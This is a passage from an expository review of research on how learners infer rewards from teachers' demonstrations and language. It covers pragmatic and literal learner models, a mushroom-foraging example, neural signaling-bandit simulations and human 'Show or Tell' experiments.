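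Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person mixes the two ways of acting from step to step. If everyone taught half the time, the pragmatic learner was 97% accurate. If each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted one real participant, its accuracy dropped to 90%, so variation between people lowered accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did. This does not fully explain the result, because at 90% the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

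Giving the pragmatic learner a better model of people did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan tested this with the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' demonstrations far better than either pure model.

They prove that a model can even predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. In their example, there are two reward functions, A and B, which the learner considers equally likely, and three possible demonstrations. The data contain three cases of A and six of B. One demonstration is ambiguous and occurs once under A and twice under B. A model that matches these frequencies exactly says that a third of demonstrations are ambiguous under either function, so the learner cannot tell A from B when it sees one. Across the three ambiguous cases, the probability it gives to the correct answers is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. A second model wrongly says that two thirds of demonstrations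 are ambiguous under B. It makes the observed demonstrations only a quarter as likely overall, but the probability of the correct answers rises to (1/3)(2/3)², or 14.8%. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the comparison.)

The worse model helps here because its error offsets an error in the learner's prior, which treats A and B as equally common even though B is twice as common in the data. With the correct prior, the accurate model would do just as well as the worse one. Better predictions therefore do not guarantee better inferences when another part of the learner's model is wrong, as is likely with people.

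### How far inferring the horizon answers the objection

Sumers and colleagues present inferring the horizon as a way to reduce this risk. It does so for one kind of error, since the learner no longer has to assume in advance how far ahead the informed agent is thinking. The learner that inferred the horizon did better than both learners that assumed one. Peltola and colleagues' mixture of honest and planned answers works in a similar way. Inferring the horizon may have helped where Milli and Dragan's mixture did not because the choice between an instruction and a description is a fairly clear sign of the horizon. A path across coloured tiles is a weaker sign of whether someone is teaching.

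The mushroom results do not contradict Milli and Dragan's, because the two literal learners differ. The literal forager infers nothing about other mushrooms from an instruction, whereas Milli and Dragan's literal learner infers rewards from everything the person does. The closest match to theirs in the mushroom study is the pragmatic learner that assumes H = 1, which treats the guide as concerned only with the visible patch. That more cautious learner did worse than the one that assumed H = 4. But all the guides were told to help, and two thirds of the tourists went on to other patches. The study did not include guides who spoke without trying to inform anyone, which is the case Milli and Dragan warn about.

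Errors unrelated to the horizon also remain. The learner still assumes that the guide maximises the tourist's reward, plans for a literal listener and doesn't mind saying something false. The last assumption was wrong, and it made the pragmatic learner do worse than the literal one on descriptions, which made up 57% of the messages. Inferring the horizon could not correct that assumption, because the model included no guide who cared about the truth at any horizon.

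A pragmatic interpretation can do little harm when the speaker reasons less deeply than the listener expects. In the image-guessing simulations of *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, pragmatic and literal listeners were about equally accurate (85.6% and 85.5%) with speakers who planned for a literal listener. With speakers who planned for a pragmatic listener, the pragmatic listener was slightly more accurate (81.2% against 80.5%). However, both kinds of speaker chose their words to inform a listener, so these simulations also leave out the case where no one is teaching.

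A learner that infers what kind of informed agent it has benefits only if it is also willing to change how it interprets what the agent says. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested this with language models that received incomplete instructions. GPT filled in the missing details in 98% of cases when the speaker expected it to, and in 79% when feedback suggested that this interpretation was probably wrong. The corresponding rates were 88.8% and 70% for Gemini, and 92.4% in both conditions for Claude. All three models rated themselves as less certain after such feedback. In a similar experiment with people, some also kept filling in the details with less confidence, while others began to vary their interpretations at random.

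## Telling compared with demonstrating, and informed agents who know less

Neither experiment shows whether language or demonstration teaches more, because the mushroom guides could only speak and the people on the coloured tiles could only act. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, put both channels into one signaling bandit and trained neural networks to play it. The networks start without a shared language, whereas human speakers already have words for useful abstractions, which could give language an advantage unrelated to the channel itself.

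The objects are coloured shapes. Colours are worth from −6 to 6, and shapes from −3 to 3. The informed agent sees the value of every feature but not the patch of three objects from which the learner will choose, so its signal has to be useful in any patch.

One part of the informed agent learns to pick the best object in a patch, and another turns the feature values into a signal. With language, the signal is a string of symbols from a vocabulary of 80 that start without meaning. With demonstrations, the agent picks an object in every possible patch, then selects one or more of these patches to show with its picks. The learner's network converts the signal into a list of numbers, compares it with each object in the learner's own patch and tends to take the closest match.

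Each pair trains on 128,000 games, and after every 32 games an algorithm adjusts both networks to raise their rewards. Because the networks train together, a demonstration can also act as a code word. The learner may learn to associate a particular patch and pick with certain rewards without working out what the pick implies.

With four colours and four shapes, lengthening messages helped until they reached about ten symbols, while the benefit of adding demonstrations levelled off at about two. Demonstrations the agent selected worked better than random ones. Language did better than demonstrations when both signals were long, even though there are about 450 billion possible signals with five demonstrations and only about 3 billion with five symbols.

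### More features and less practice

Yu and colleagues then made the task harder by adding colours and shapes, with messages of ten symbols or two demonstrations:

| Colours and shapes | Features | Possible reward functions | Possible patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 6 | 36 | 84 |
| 4 of each | 8 | 576 | 560 |
| 5 of each | 10 | 14,400 | 2,300 |
| 6 of each | 12 | 518,400 | 7,140 |

The pairs trained on 80% of the reward functions and were tested on the rest. Demonstrations did better on the new reward functions when there were three colours and three shapes, but language did better with four or more of each. Results with language stayed about level at four and five and dipped slightly at six, while results with demonstrations kept falling. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of general statements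 such as "red is good".

Their prediction that demonstrations may be better for simple tasks is based only on the smallest game. In that game, the language pair had only about 29 reward functions to practise on, and it did well on those but poorly on new ones. A guide and a forager who both speak English would not have this problem.

The other prediction is that language holds up better than demonstration when the informed agent is less competent. Yu and colleagues reduced the share of reward functions used in training from 70% to 5%. The demonstration pair's results dropped sharply at around 20%. At 5%, its learner did no better than chance, while the language learner still did well above chance. In the run the researchers examined, the language learner's partner used only two different messages, which could convey only broad information. Even a pair trained on 80% of the reward functions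 used messages broadly, with one message tending to mean that red, blue, squares and circles were good.

This experiment provides less evidence about partly informed agents than it seems to, because the informed agent still sees the true value of every feature during the test. Both it and the learner lack practice at turning values into signals. The demonstrated picks also come from a poorly trained network, so some of them may be wrong. The experiment therefore shows which code still works after too little training, but it doesn't test an agent that is mistaken about the rewards.

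### Three picks or one sentence

In the mushroom problem, one can count how many picks it takes to replace a sentence. Suppose the guide wants the forager to know that blue is worth −2. The forager knows that every feature is worth a whole number from −2 to 2 and that each patch has a single best mushroom. As a literal learner, it assumes only that the guide picks the best mushroom in each patch. Three patches are enough:

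| Guide picks | Guide leaves | What the forager can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted red | Solid red, striped blue | Spots are worth at least 1 more than solid |
| Solid green | Spotted red, striped blue | Green beats red by more than spots beat solid, so by at least 2 |
| Solid red | Spotted blue, striped blue | Red beats blue by more than spots beat solid, so by at least 2 |

Green is therefore worth at least 4 more than blue. The only values that far apart are 2 and −2, so blue must be worth −2. The sentence "blue is −2" conveys this in one step, but the three picks also reveal the values of green and red.

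The guide has to choose the patches well. Of the 84 possible patches, 77 have a single best mushroom, and only four of those would let the forager rule out the possibility that blue is worth −1 and everything else is unchanged. If the forager watched the guide in random patches drawn from the 77, it would take about 19 patches on average to see one of the four.

The forager also has to know the range of possible values. Otherwise no number of picks would be enough, because doubling all six values would not change any pick. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same limit applies to several other channels. If the informed agent never makes mistakes, the learner can infer from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops only that one course of action is worth at least as much as another.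 Demonstrations narrowed down the rewards most when the learner received five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration implies many comparisons, but direct comparisons did best when feedback was unlimited. The study did not include language, which can convey the size of a value as well as the order of values.

People seem to need a similar number of examples to match a general sentence. In *How many observations is one generic worth?*, Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum showed adults unfamiliar kinds of birds, flowers and objects, and asked how likely the next one was to have a certain feature. A sentence such as "Feps have white wings" had about the same effect as two or three examples that a scientist in the story showed on purpose. However, these participants were learning how common a feature is, not how much it is worth.

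### When the informed agent is wrong

A wrong sentence can do as much harm as a correct one does good. Suppose the guide mixes up the colours and says "green is −2". A literal learner then averages −0.96 points per choice over all 84 patches, instead of the 0.96 it earns after "blue is −2". If the guide names the right colour with probability p and otherwise makes this mistake, the sentence is worth

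0.96(2p − 1)

points per choice on average. A guide who is 90% sure should speak, for an expected 0.77 points, and one who is less than 50% sure should say nothing.

The forager may not discover the mistake from its own results. While it believes the warning, it takes a green mushroom only when all three in the patch are green, which happens in one patch in 84. False praise is easier to correct, because if the guide says "blue is +2", the forager picks blue mushrooms and soon sees how little they are worth.

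False warnings also had lasting effects in the video games that Colas and colleagues used to study written advice. About 11% of the messages that people wrote contained errors. In one game, a message falsely warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the simulated player who received it never touched those blocks in the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average.

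A single mistaken pick does less damage in the mushroom example. If the guide took the spotted blue mushroom in the third patch by mistake, the forager would still know from the other two patches that spotted is better than solid and green is better than red, but it wouldn't know whether blue is worse than red.

Informed agents who know only part of the truth can still be useful. Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten simulated players, in which each player had two lives in a game and then wrote advice for the next player. Performance improved along the chain in eight of the ten games, and in the other two the first player had already mastered the game. But in two of the eight, later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these games had two good strategies, and a message could describe only one, which discouraged the next players from trying the other.

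### People who show or tell

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence from people. It uses a rule-learning game rather than a bandit problem. The learner steers a character for eight seconds, collects several coloured shapes and then sees the net score. Each shape is worth 1 or −1, depending on its colour, its form and whether it is solid or hollow. The informed agent sees the values and teaches after each of ten rounds. In one condition it sends chat messages, and in the other it replays the round while the learner watches.

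In the first experiment, 208 pairs finished the game. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as "blue is good". Harder rules depended on combinations of features, such as "solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones are good". Under that rule, "pink is good" would be useless because half the pink shapes lose a point. At the end, learners said what each of the eight kinds of object was worth.

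Language taught the rules better overall, and its advantage grew as the rules became harder (both p < 0.001). The fitted model implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence that they differed in this from learners taught with language is weak (p = 0.045).

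Sumers and colleagues suspected that language did better because it lets people name the features in a rule, while a demonstration can only show particular objects. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, they hid the colours and shapes from some of the informed agents, who then saw only where the good and bad objects were. Those who used language had to write things like "first 3 positive", which was of little use in the next round because the map changed. Their learners did much worse, while hiding the features made little difference to learners who saw demonstrations.

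An earlier version of the game, by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, shows how large this effect can be. The maximum score was 186, and people who played without an informed agent averaged 59. Learners with an informed agent had these averages:

| Channel | Informed agent sees colours and shapes | Informed agent sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

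Chat did no better than having no informed agent when the players had no shared features to refer to. When both players saw the same features, chat did about as well as demonstration overall, but taught some details more precisely. Only the chat learners whose partners saw the features gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape.

### What the comparisons leave out

The informed agent never has to give up reward to demonstrate in these experiments. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, it can show its pick in any patch without going there. In the 2020 game, the informed agent's score did not count, so it would have lost nothing by collecting a bad object to teach the learner. Most people played for the highest score, and in the 2023 study 75% of demonstrations reached it. The experiments therefore mainly compared language with ordinary good play, rather than with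 planned picks like the three in the mushroom example. People might plan their demonstrations more carefully if they had more than eight seconds to act.

A guide who had to walk to three particular patches would have a good reason to speak instead. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026) compares words with hand gestures in a task where one person tells another how to build a tower. It extends a version of the Rational Speech Acts model that subtracts a penalty for each message, and lets the mix of words and gestures change as the pair repeat the task. A similar model of the mushroom guide would need separate penalties for speaking and picking, and a measure of how likely the forager is to understand each word.

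Simulated partners may also misrepresent how people teach. In an experiment with 295 people, *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025) found that learners recovered the patterns behind a sequence better when the examples were simple, as a standard model of teaching predicts. But they learned best from examples chosen by people rather than by the model. Human teachers apparently make assumptions about learners that the model leaves out. Yu and colleagues' networks could differ from people in the same way, and the researchers present their two results as predictions to test with human players.
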